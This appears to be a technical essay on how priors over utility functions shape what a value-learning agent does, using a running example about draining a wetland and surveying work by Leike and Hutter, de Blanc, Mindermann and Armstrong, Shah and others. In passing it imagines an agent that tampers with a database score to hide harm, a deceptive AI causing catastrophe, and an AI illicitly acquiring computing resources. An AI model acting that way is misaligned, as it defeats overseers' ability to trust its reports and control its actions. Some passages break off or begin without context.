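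A world model can favour the wrong candidate. A model built from harvest records and grain prices would shorten the description of u1 more than that of u2. The shortest pointer may also refer to the wrong thing, such as the score that ecologists enter in a database instead of the wetland. An agent with that goal could drain the wetland and edit the database to keep the score high.

### The choice of language

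Programs also have different lengths in different languages. Theorists call the chosen language, or the idealised computer that runs it, the reference machine. For any two reference machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every u,

$$|K_U(u) - K_V(u)| \le c$$

This result, the invariance theorem, holds because a program for one machine can run on the other when prefixed with a translator, whose length does not depend on u. But c can be arbitrarily large. If c is 10, changing the machine could turn odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of u1 into odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of u2.

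When an agent only makes predictions, changing the universal Turing machine that defines its simplicity prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Leike and Hutter, shows that AIXI has no such guarantee when it acts. A single error at the start is enough to destroy the wetland permanently.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine that everyone could accept. He treated shorter translators as more probable ways of getting from one machine to another and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. Designers could instead accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard.

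### Two bad priors and their analogues for utility functions

Leike and Hutter construct two reference machines that make AIXI behave badly. The first produces an indifference prior for an AIXI that counts only the rewards from its first m steps. Every program on this machine begins with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. If there are two possible actions, a 1 swaps them at that step and a 0 leaves them unchanged. All m-bit strings have equal weight, so the agent's forecasts for those m steps are the same whatever it does. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties.

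The second produces the dogmatic prior, the extreme example from earlier that keeps AIXI following some policy π. To construct it, let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all computable environments, and let ν be the threatening environment, which copies ξ until the agent departs from π and then pays 0 forever. For a small number ε, the new prior is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

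ν has a relative weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has ε/(1 + ε), and these weights don't change while AIXI follows π. Departing from π is worth 0 under ν and, because rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most 1 under ξ. The weighted average is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so AIXI keeps following π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. AIXI will stick to π even though it could do better by tossing a coin. An AIXI that cared only about its next reward would not stick to π, because the threat affects only later rewards.

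Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural. Limiting the length of translators would exclude the first machine if m is large, since a program for the ordinary machine needs m extra bits to run on it. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude because, with ε at 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and the translator in the other direction is short if π is simple.

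Both theorems concern priors over environments, not utility functions. A value learner that already knows how land and water behave can have a sensible prior over environments but a bad one over utility functions, so analogous theorems for utility functions are worth working out.

A single bit can make a simplicity prior indifferent between all outcomes. If one bit in front of every program determines whether the machine reverses the sign of the utility function, then u and −u have exactly the same probability, and every outcome has an average utility of zero, provided that the average exists. This is fairly harmless for the wetland, because draining it now is worth 0 and an agent that expects informative votes will therefore wait for them.

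A dogmatic prior over utility functions is more dangerous. Dewey's formula lets a utility function depend on the whole history, so one candidate could give +10 if the agent drains the wetland on its first day and −1,000 if it doesn't. If the description language makes this candidate short enough to get half of the probability, the candidate contributes −500 to the expected utility of keeping the wetland, and no vote arrives in time to change that. If the candidate set a later deadline, votes could count against it, but only if the designers' likelihoods made those votes less probable under it than under u2. The environment ν keeps its probability without any such choice by the designers, because it automatically makes the same forecasts as ξ.

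A dogmatic prior can also favour doing nothing. That would save the wetland, even if u1 was right and the district needed the farmland.

### Events that have never happened

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, applies the idea that simplicity depends on the choice of language to forecasts of unprecedented disasters. Its author calls a probability canonical if the available evidence leads all reasonable scientific frameworks to roughly the same number. The probability of a large asteroid strike is canonical because routine observations of orbits bear on it directly, but the author argues that the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI is not canonical.

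The essay models two schools of thought as two reference machines. A disaster brought about by a deceptive AI has a short description on one machine, while a future in which institutions keep AI safe has a short description on the other. If both schools predict everything seen so far equally well, the evidence doesn't change the odds between them, which were set by the choice of machine. Adding moderate hypotheses doesn't solve this if changing the machine shortens one whole group of hypotheses and lengthens another. Some evidence may even push the schools further apart. For example, if an AI system finds many unknown security flaws in software, one school sees a loss of control and the other sees a warning that will prompt regulation. The author does not conclude that all probabilities are equally good, because the length of the translators between the two machines limits how far they can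 disagree.

A reader replied in the comments that strong evidence is common. If the inhabitants of a planet that had never suffered a large impact saw a moon-sized meteor approaching, they could predict the result from physics and geology. Arguments about AI similarly depend on claims about algorithms and economics, about which we already have a great deal of evidence. The author answered that the inhabitants know how meteors work, whereas people disagree about the mechanism by which AI would cause or avoid a disaster. More computing power would not help us choose between two theories that make the same predictions. The author proposes that the rival schools agree in advance on an earlier event, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on what it would mean.

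The essay assumes that the rival theories make the same predictions, and the dispute depends on whether they do. The assumption seems too strong as a general rule, because theories that disagree about a mechanism usually make different predictions about something short of the final disaster. Identical and differing predictions can both arise in the wetland example. An agent that waits and learns from votes overcomes a ten-bit disadvantage after about 18 votes on average, while the agent that learns only from rewards never overcomes it as long as it keeps the land.

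### Numbers that grow faster than probabilities shrink

Translators limit how much a new language can change the odds, but nothing so far limits the size of the utilities. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment that fits its observations. If the agent has a computable utility function, its expected utilities converge only when that function is bounded, meaning that its values stay between two fixed limits. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and have utility functions over everything they perceive. If such a function is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it also has no lower limit, the expected utility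 is always undefined.

The proof relies on short programs that print enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. B(n) exceeds any computable function of n for infinitely many values of n. For each program that prints such a number, de Blanc constructs an environment that fits all the observations so far and then delivers at least that much utility. The environment's description is only slightly longer than the program, so its probability has a computable lower bound. Infinitely often, the utility exceeds the reciprocal of that bound, so infinitely many terms in the expected-utility sum are at least 1. The construction works after any finite history, so learning doesn't make the sum converge.

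A value learner can have this problem even if each of its candidates is bounded. For example, if u1 is multiplied by 2^1000, describing the multiplier might take 20 extra bits, which divides the probability by about a million but multiplies the stakes by a number with over 300 digits. There are endlessly many larger multipliers with short descriptions, and each resulting candidate also has a negative version. The sum for draining then does not converge, so Dewey's formula gives no answer. Range normalisation removes the problem by turning all positive multiples of u1 into the same function.

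De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution to the original problem. Designers could also consider fewer environments, or use an uncomputable utility function, since some unbounded ones have finite averages. Another option is to make utility depend on the world instead of the agent's perceptions, although the averages might still fail to converge. De Blanc considers the focus on perceptions the most questionable assumption in the later proof, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of their families.

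### Histories that end

Some programs predict the first hundred observations and then print nothing more, and no algorithm can weed all of them out in advance. For a history x, Wyeth and Hutter measure the gap that such programs leave by

$$L(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_a \nu(xa)$$

Here ν(x) is the probability that the hypothesis ν assigns to histories beginning with x, and the sum covers every one-step continuation of x. If L(x) is the chance that the agent dies after x, the utility function must also be defined on histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. An agent could then consider every way of assigning that probability and value each policy by its worst result. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they accept that ignorance alone doesn't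 justify pessimism.

Whether the gap represents death or ignorance can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the history each time. A reward at step t counts for 2^−t of its value. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the gap represents death, which brings no further reward, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it represents ignorance, the missing steps bring at least the smallest possible reward, which is 1, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3 even under the pessimistic rule.

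The zero point of a utility function also matters. Adding a constant normally changes nothing, but if death scores 0 and every other outcome is negative, the agent will prefer to die. In the wetland table, u2 gives a living marsh 0 and a drained one −10, so a history that ends would score the same as a living marsh.

Some utility functions over histories have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that earns 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t. It should act eventually, but acting one step later is always better. A wetland agent that didn't discount the future and received an informative vote every year would have the same problem, because it could always improve its decision by waiting for one more vote. Wyeth and Hutter guarantee a best policy by requiring the utility function to be continuous, so that later and later events make less and less difference. Discounting can make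 the utility function continuous, but it also gives the wetland agent a reason to drain early.

### Separating values from mistakes

The votes count as evidence only because the designers supplied the likelihoods, 0.6 under u2 and 0.2 under u1, which describe how people turn what they value into votes. Designers might hope that an agent could learn this relationship too, by looking for the simplest explanation of how people behave.

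Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a prior favouring simplicity cannot identify a person's reward function from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They assume the agent knows the policy perfectly and has to infer the planner and reward function behind it. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy. Everitt and others had already proved that, whatever the agent then does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

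Suppose the people of the district always vote to restore marshes. At least five pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward function | What an agent maximising this reward would want |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly rational | Living marshes are good | To keep the wetland |
| Votes for restoration whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Nothing in particular |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each vote for restoration | More votes for restoration |
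| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each vote for restoration | Fewer votes for restoration |
| Roughly rational, but pursues the opposite of its reward | Living marshes are bad | To drain the wetland |

A simplicity prior does not single out the first pair. Applying a planner to a reward function is a short operation, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces. A program can also build the second, third and fourth pairs from the policy in a few short steps, so the descriptions of these degenerate pairs are within a small constant of the shortest possible length. This result holds only in a reasonable language, which Mindermann and Armstrong define as one where these operations take few bits. Otherwise, someone could design a language that describes the first pair with a single 0.

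They also conjecture that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record how far people fall short of what they want in each situation. Judgements about this vary between cultures and people, and even one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. People have also studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to derive values from behaviour.

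Critics reply that the argument works only if the intended pair takes longer to describe than the shortest way of producing the policy. If people really do pursue values with imperfect planning, that shortest way might involve specifying the intended pair. The argument may also prove too much, because a similar one applies to physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and that division also has degenerate versions, such as a starting condition that contains the whole history and laws that do nothing. If simplicity can still pick out the right division in physics, perhaps it can do the same for values and planning.

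In the argument's defence, simplicity may work well for prediction, but an agent can predict behaviour without dividing it into values and mistakes. The intended pair contains information about people's mistakes, while the second and third pairs contain almost none because they imply that nobody ever makes one. Unless a short program can extract this information from behaviour, the intended pair must be longer. Nobody can calculate the lengths, so whether it is longer remains open. Ruling out the listed degenerate pairs by hand would take only a couple of bits, but others nearly as bad would replace them.

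The fifth pair, which reverses both the planner and the reward, is harder to rule out. The reversal takes only a few bits, and repeating it restores the original pair, so the two descriptions must be similar in length. An agent that chose the shortest description might pick the right pair, but a value learner gives weight to both. If the reversed pair is one bit longer and there are no other candidates, its probability is 1/3. Draining the wetland then has an average utility of −3.3, so the agent keeps it. If the description language happens to make the reversed pair one bit shorter instead, the average is +3.3. Both pairs predict exactly the same votes, so waiting for more votes would not help the agent tell them apart, and it drains the wetland on its first day.

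Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that designers must add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. People seem to share some of these already, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. One such assumption is that people do not reliably vote for the opposite of what they value. The wetland agent's designers made this assumption when they set the likelihoods at 0.6 and 0.2.

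## Priors built from data and theories about human values

A simplicity prior uses no facts about people. Designers who want to use such facts could base the prior on what people elsewhere have wanted, how people come to value things, or what people have already done with the land.

### Learning from other districts

Suppose the agent has records from many districts that once had to decide about a marsh. It can treat each district's values as one sample from a common distribution, estimate that distribution from the records, and use it as the prior for a new district. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) applies it to reward functions. In the paper's model, each demonstrator has a separate reward function, drawn from a common distribution that the learner doesn't know at first, so the learner can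 find out something about the others by watching one person. The learner can pick the single distribution that best fits the demonstrations, which is called empirical Bayes, or keep probabilities over many distributions, as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do.

The calculation is simple if everything follows a normal distribution. Let v be what draining is really worth to a district, on the scale of the wetland table. Across districts, v has mean M and variance A. A survey of the new district gives z, which equals v plus a random error with variance σ². The best estimate of v is then

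$$\hat{v} = M + B(z - M), \qquad B = \frac{A}{A + \sigma^2}$$

B lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate always falls between the survey result and the group mean.

Suppose most districts gained from drainage, so that M is 4 with a standard deviation of 3, and the survey error has a standard deviation of 4. B is then 9/25, or 0.36. The new district is unusual because it depends on its marsh, and draining would be worth −6 to it. Even if the survey gives the true value of −6, the estimate is 4 + 0.36 × (−10) = +0.4. If the agent expects no more evidence, it drains the marsh. A second survey with the same result would have raised B to 0.53 and lowered the estimate to −1.3.

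Before any survey, the estimate is the group mean, 4. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 then drains at once, even if waiting one period would reveal v exactly, because waiting is worth only 3.7. If the standard deviation across districts were 6 instead of 3, waiting would be worth 4.4 and the agent would wait. Its first action depends on both the average district and how much it thinks districts vary. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, warns that treating an estimated prior as known ignores the error in the estimate, which can be large when there are few cases. An agent that makes this mistake will be too confident about the new district and too quick to drain.

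### Who loses from a group prior

Pulling estimates toward the group mean usually makes them more accurate. The chapter illustrates this with the batting averages of 18 baseball players early in the 1970 season. Pulling each average toward the group mean cut the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season by 72 percent. But the method predicted .294 for Roberto Clemente, who had started at .400 and went on to hit .346. In a simulation with ten cases, the method improved the estimates for nine and nearly doubled the error for the tenth, which was far from the others.

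Pericchi and Pérez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, attribute the problem partly to the normal prior, which moves every case the same fraction of the way to the mean, however unusual it is. Increasing the prior's variance weakens the pull on every case, not just exceptional ones. They recommend priors with heavier tails, which make extreme values more probable. Under a Laplace prior, the pull stops growing once a case is far enough from the mean. Under a Cauchy prior, whose tails are heavier still, the pull shrinks toward zero as that distance grows.

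For the unusual district, a Cauchy prior with the same centre and quartiles changes the estimate from +0.4 to about −1.7, so the agent keeps the land. The chapter's simpler remedy is to limit how far the prior can move an estimate from the direct evidence. With a limit of one standard error, the estimate would be −2.

Both remedies need a survey. Before the survey, an agent with a matching Laplace prior still drains, because draining is worth 4 and waiting is worth 3.9. A Cauchy distribution has no mean, so Dewey's formula can't be evaluated until the designers cut off the distribution's tails.

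The designers also have to decide which districts belong in the group. If they compare a fishing district with grain-growing ones, M will be too high. The records may also be biased. If landowners both decided whether to drain and wrote the reports, M measures what drainage was worth to landowners.

A similar problem arises with moral judgements. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) used answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Its hierarchical model predicted five of a respondent's answers from the other eight. The model's accuracy rose as the number of respondents grew from 4 to 128, while a model that treated each person separately did not improve. The scenarios vary the characters' age, gender, fitness and social status. If respondents tend to spare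 fit people or those with high status, the group prior will include that preference, and an agent will apply it to people it has no data on.

### A prior designed for adjustment

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a prior for neural networks that compute rewards from images. They had demonstrations of many training tasks and divided those for each task into two sets. Starting from parameters θ, they adjusted the network to the first set:

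$$\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

L_train is lower when the network's rewards make the demonstrations more probable, and α sets the size of the adjustment. They then tested φ on the second set and changed θ so that the adjusted network would do better on it. After many tasks, the network could start from θ and learn a new task from a few demonstrations.

A few such adjustments are equivalent, for simple models, to finding the most probable parameters under a Gaussian prior centred on θ, but the equivalence is only rough for deep networks.

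In simulated houses, the agent had to find an object or carry it to another place. With θ and five demonstrations of a new task, it succeeded 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent for a network trained from scratch. A network first trained to do as well as possible on all the training tasks together, then adjusted in the same way, succeeded 60.8 percent of the time. When Xu and colleagues used θ without any demonstrations of the new task, the agent succeeded only 20.7 percent of the time.

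A prior can therefore be excellent for learning but a poor guide to the first action. This does little harm if the agent carries a cup to the wrong room, but a wetland agent that drained a marsh before seeing a demonstration would be acting on θ when it is least reliable. The method also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so practice on reversible household jobs may not prepare an agent for draining a marsh.

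### Whose welfare counts

Psychological theories can narrow down the possible utility functions before the agent has much data. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how people trade their own welfare against that of others. In slightly simplified notation, person i's utility is

$$U_i = (1 - c_i) R_i + c_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} R_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \varphi_{ij} + \sum_p w_i^p f^p(i, j)$$

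R_j is person j's welfare, and c_i measures how much person i cares about others. The weight α_ij that i gives to j combines any special attachment, φ_ij, with a part that comes from general principles. In that second part, f^p(i, j) is 1 if i and j have relationship p and 0 otherwise, and w_i^p is the importance i attaches to that relationship. The relationships include being relatives, belonging to the same group, having helped each other, and both being people. People's weights vary around their group's norm, so this is also a hierarchical model.

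A learner needs to estimate only a few weights instead of a separate value for every pair of people. The wetland agent could estimate them from how villagers shared out relief money after a storm, then apply them to a marsh that nobody has discussed. Suppose draining the marsh would bring a villager's neighbours a total gain of 10 and cause strangers downstream a loss of 15 through flooding. If the villager gives a weight of 0.5 to group membership and 0.2 to all people, the neighbours count for 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and the strangers for 0.2. The balance is 7 − 3 = +4, which favours draining. If the weights are 0.1 and 0.6 instead, the balance is 7 − 9 = −2, which favours leaving the marsh undrained.

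An agent that learns these weights accurately will learn to neglect outsiders if the villagers do. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues warn that the values a learner acquires "might reflect group biases". Their simulated learners mostly observed relatives and members of their own group, and remained quite uncertain about what outsiders valued. The structure of the theory also matters, because a marsh has no welfare in this model and so counts only through the people it benefits. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that a machine with too much built-in structure may fail to capture the diversity of people's moral theories.

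They also simulated how moral weights change. Learners adopted the values of people they cared about, and revised their principles when these conflicted with their feelings for a particular person. When a quarter of each generation formed a new attachment to someone chosen at random, concern for people in general outweighed loyalty to family and group after three generations. This took about ten generations when people mostly formed attachments within their own group. The simulations aren't forecasts, but they show why it is risky to drain a marsh permanently based on weights learned from one generation.

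### Inferring values from other values

Most people have never shown how they feel about a scorpion in their bedroom, yet we can be confident that they don't want one. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), this is an example of a general method. People value many things because of their effects on other things they value, so an agent that knows some of a person's values can infer others. For an outcome o,

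$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much o changes the expected value of a further outcome xᵢ, according to the person's beliefs about cause and effect.

Suppose the people of the district value a good harvest at 40 and a flood at −100, and don't care about drainage for its own sake. They believe that draining would raise the chance of a good harvest from 0.5 to 0.75, which is worth +10, and the chance of a flood from 0.1 to 0.3, which is worth −20. The agent can infer that they value draining at −10, even if they have never voted on whether to drain a marsh.

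This is useful before an irreversible action because the agent doesn't need to have seen anything similar. De Font-Reaulx argues that statistical methods are least reliable for unprecedented catastrophes, whereas an agent that understands why people value things can easily infer that they would want to avoid one. But the agent must learn the reasons for people's choices as well as the choices themselves. If it sees someone get a flu vaccine and concludes that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, it cannot infer that the person wants to avoid flu.

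De Font-Reaulx rejects the common claim that human values are irreducibly complex. If De Font-Reaulx is right, a simplicity prior may be less biased against human values than it seems, at least for an agent with a good world model. But the agent still has to learn the basic values r(o) in some other way. If it doesn't learn that people love the marsh for its own sake, the formula will represent them as indifferent to it.

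The method also copies false beliefs. If the people don't realise that the marsh holds back floods, the flood term disappears and the agent infers that they value draining at +10. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they think it is harmless. In the wetland case, there is a good argument for using the agent's own flood forecast, since the people would otherwise discover their mistake only after the marsh was gone. The decision would then depend on that forecast and on the agent's judgement about which of people's beliefs to replace.

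### An unbroken vase as evidence

An agent can also learn something about people's preferences from the state of the world before it acts. In an example from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it.

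To make this inference, the robot considers every sequence of states and actions that could have led to the present state s₀. If Alice started T steps ago and her reward function has weights θ, the probability of finding the room in state s₀ is

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{past paths}} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

π_t is Alice's policy, which favours better actions much as the expert's does in Ramachandran and Amir's model. P gives the probability that an action leads to a particular next state. The robot combines this likelihood with a Gaussian prior over θ and looks for the most probable weights. It then adds the inferred reward to the one it received as an instruction.

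Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds:

| Environment | Instruction | What the robot inferred | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Go to the door | Broken vases are bad | Walked around the vase |
| Moving toy train | Go to the door | Broken trains are bad, but the train's position doesn't matter | Avoided the train and the vase |
| Apple trees, two apples in a basket | None | Apples should go in the basket | Picked apples |
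| Toy train, one of two batteries used | Go to the door | The train should keep running | Delivered the other battery |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Go to the door | Almost nothing about vases | Broke the vase |

For comparison, a robot that followed only its instruction broke the vase in the first room. Another, penalized for any departure from the initial state, immediately broke the toy train to stop it from moving.

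The robot failed with the distant vase because it knew where Alice had started. No sensible route from there would have taken her near the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. When the robot treated all starting positions as equally likely, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and so it avoided the vase.

These robots had exact models of how their worlds worked, and the researchers had chosen the features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced hand-chosen features with learned ones and trained models to simulate human actions backwards in time. Its algorithm could reproduce a particular skill in simulated physical environments from a single state.

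### Fifty years of an undrained marsh

In the wetland example, the method gives the agent evidence on its first day, before any vote. Suppose people have had the means to drain the marsh for fifty years, and that each year they would have drained it with a probability of 5 percent if u1 is right and 1 percent if u2 is right. The marsh then had a 7.7 percent chance of surviving under u1 and a 60.5 percent chance under u2, so its survival divides the odds on u1 by about 7.9. An agent that began at p = 0.6 now gives u1 a probability of 0.16 and keeps the land. An agent that began at p = 0.99 still gives u1 a probability of 0.93 and, with a discount factor of 0.9, drains the marsh even if waiting one period would reveal the right candidate. Six more years of survival would have lowered that probability enough for the agent to wait.

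The agent needs to know how long people have been able to change their environment. Shah and colleagues found that when the robot assumed too short a period, it remained unsure what Alice wanted. When it assumed too long a period, it could still learn what to avoid but could miss what she wanted done. If it thought Alice had collected only two apples in a hundred steps, it would conclude that she didn't care much about apples. A wetland agent that assumes too long a period will tend to overestimate how much people value the marsh, which is the safer error when draining is the only irreversible action.

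Survival is not evidence of a preference if people could not have changed the outcome. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People need it, but their choices didn't keep it there, so the method would not infer that they want it. The marsh may likewise have survived only because the district had no pumps. Both candidates then predict its survival equally well, and p stays the same. An agent that brings the first pumps can't learn from the marsh's survival whether people would mind losing it.

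The agent may drain the marsh even if its inference is correct. The inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, while following an instruction usually requires a change. Shah and colleagues add the two, with an adjustable weight on the instruction. If the district asks for more grain, that weight determines whether the agent drains the marsh, just as the choice of units did for u1 and u2.

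The state of the land also depends on who had the power to change it. Shah and colleagues model a single person, but a district contains people with conflicting interests. The marsh might have survived because a landlord kept it for shooting and evicted families who wanted to farm there. The agent would then mistake the landlord's preference for the district's. It could still correct this mistake if the families' descendants explained what happened, because it would have kept the marsh. But if a company drained the marsh next door despite the objections of fishing families, the agent would count those fields as evidence for u1 and might drain a second marsh.

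*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) used it to explain how people guess what word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. Ten or so blocks can spell hundreds of words, so an observer considers a few plausible ones and weighs them using Bayes' rule.

Newer systems also revise their candidates. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) weights each hypothesis by how well it fits the data, replaces poor hypotheses with copies of good ones, and has a language model rewrite the copies so that they differ. It keeps the weights fairly even at first, so that a little early evidence can't eliminate most of the pool. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), each hypothesis consists of an English description and a Python program, which makes its predictions definite. When these systems rewrite a hypothesis to fit the evidence, that evidence supports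 it less than the fit suggests. The same problem arose when a program invented u2 to explain past votes.

An agent that received the first would behave as if p were 1. Designers could keep the whole final population, but they shouldn't use e^f(r) as the probabilities of its members, because the fitness is an average over states and these weights would not become more concentrated as evidence accumulated.

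A program can also contain all the right quantities and still reward the wrong thing. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) started with a program written by a language model and learned a correction from people's preferences. On one set of robot tasks, this was the best of three priors. In simulated walking, the program included forward speed, upright posture and height, but combined them so that standing still earned a reward, so the correction first had to cancel part of the prior. This slows learning in a simulator, but the correction would come too late if the program had already led an agent to drain a marsh.

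### A good average and a good spread

A prior over rewards can have a good average but a bad spread. An agent that must act now chooses its action based on the average, but if it can wait, it uses the spread to decide whether to act now or later.

Both methods need some data first, so neither can help an agent that drains the wetland on its first day.

### Names, places and unusual cases

Asking a language model the same question in different words doesn't produce independent answers. *AutoElicit* (2024) builds a prior from many paraphrases of the same request, whose differences are meant to reflect real uncertainty. Zou and Liu found that errors from different paraphrases had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, so nearly all the paraphrases were wrong in the same way.

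In a preliminary test, letting models search the web made two of the more accurate ones worse. If a language model similarly falls back on a typical answer when it knows little about a district, it may miss that this district depends on its marsh.

### Common sense and shared mistakes

Common sense in the prior might prevent most early harm, because a language model trained on so much human writing should rarely give a high probability to a goal most people would hate.

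The evidence on ordinary choices is more modest. On two travel datasets, Arcanjo and colleagues' method made about half as many wrong first predictions as a prior centred on zero, which did worse than guessing there. It made only about a tenth fewer than that prior for Chinese car buyers and for Americans deciding whether to buy an electric car. Zou and Liu tested 18 outside problems selected by a fixed rule. They found that the language model's average clearly helped on six and hurt on four, increasing the error on those four by 9 to 57 percent. It made little difference on the rest.

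Neither test is quite fair to the claim, because survey designers choose options that people find hard to decide between, while the worst things an agent could do, such as putting scorpions in people's bedrooms, are mostly easy to recognise. Common sense probably does remove much of the harm from goals that almost everyone rejects. It helps less with the wetland, where people disagree and there is plenty of text on both sides, so an agent with common sense could still start at p = 0.99.

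## Pretrained language models as priors over rewards

Records from other districts may not exist when a decision is new. But people have written a great deal about what they want, and developers train language models to predict such text one word at a time. To predict how a letter to a newspaper continues after "Now that the marsh is gone", a model needs some expectation about what people who live near marshes care about. Shopping reviews and court judgments require similar expectations. The model need not share the writers' goals to learn these regularities, and a value learner can use them as a prior. (Some designers instead use the model's own behaviour as a base policy.)

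In 2023, Kwon and colleagues used a language model's judgements directly as rewards for training another agent. Using the judgements as a prior relies on them less, because later evidence can correct a prior.

### Asking for trade-offs

The most direct method is to describe u1 and u2 to a language model and ask for p. But a probability doesn't fix the units, so an answer of 0.6 doesn't determine whether the agent should drain the wetland. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, ask for trade-offs instead. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a train and a car. If xⱼ lists the attributes of option j, such as price and travel time, and β lists how much each attribute matters to the traveller, the probability of choosing j is

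$$P(j) = \frac{e^{x_j \cdot \beta}}{\sum_l e^{x_l \cdot \beta}}$$

The language model receives a short profile of the traveller and estimates how many francs they would pay to save an hour. If the estimate is V and spending one franc lowers utility by c units, each minute of travel gets a weight of −cV/60. After some rescaling, the estimates give the mean μ of a normal prior, β ~ N(μ, σ²I). The researchers chose the standard deviation σ themselves and used the same value for every weight. The traveller's real choices then update the prior by Bayes' rule.

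The wetland agent could ask how much a household would pay to keep the marsh and how much for the extra grain. Both utility functions would then be measured in money, although this gives more weight to richer households.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets of people's choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. With no data on a new person, the prior predicted 44 to 63 percent of that person's choices correctly, which was 5 to 40 percentage points better than a prior centred on zero. To find out how much data this saved, the researchers fitted hierarchical models to surveys of different sizes. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, the language model's prior did as well as a hierarchical model fitted to about 6 to 40 people. On plain accuracy, it matched a model fitted to at most about six people on every dataset but one.

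Other studies also found that language model priors save only a modest amount of data. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for 178 statistics about pay, company funding and health, and found that the models' priors were worth about five samples from the real data. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) modelled harmful side effects in clinical trials. Using language model priors and 80 percent of the data, its method did at least as well as a standard method using all the data. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) predicted the prices of New York houses sold after the model's training had ended, so the model could not have memorised them. With 20 sales to learn from, the model's prior reduced the error by 5.8 percent compared with the best standard prior, but with 100 sales it had no advantage.

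If an agent can wait, it can survey forty households, and it would then have little need for the language model's guess about their preferences. The prior is more useful for people nobody can survey, such as those not yet born, but nobody can check whether it is accurate for them.

A language model can also reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs by indicating what to ignore. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), a robot arm learned how people wanted it to deliver a coffee mug. Nineteen numbers described the positions and rotations of the robot, the person and the objects. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marked which of these numbers mattered. Training penalized the robot's reward function if changing an unmarked number changed the reward. The method performed up to 15 percent better than earlier language-based methods, with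 up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. Because it used a penalty instead of deleting the unmarked numbers, the robot could still learn from a number that the language model had wrongly left unmarked.

### Proposing candidates and reweighting them

Asking for trade-offs works only if someone has listed the attributes. A language model can also propose candidate utility functions, which might have helped the wetland agent whose designers forgot u2.

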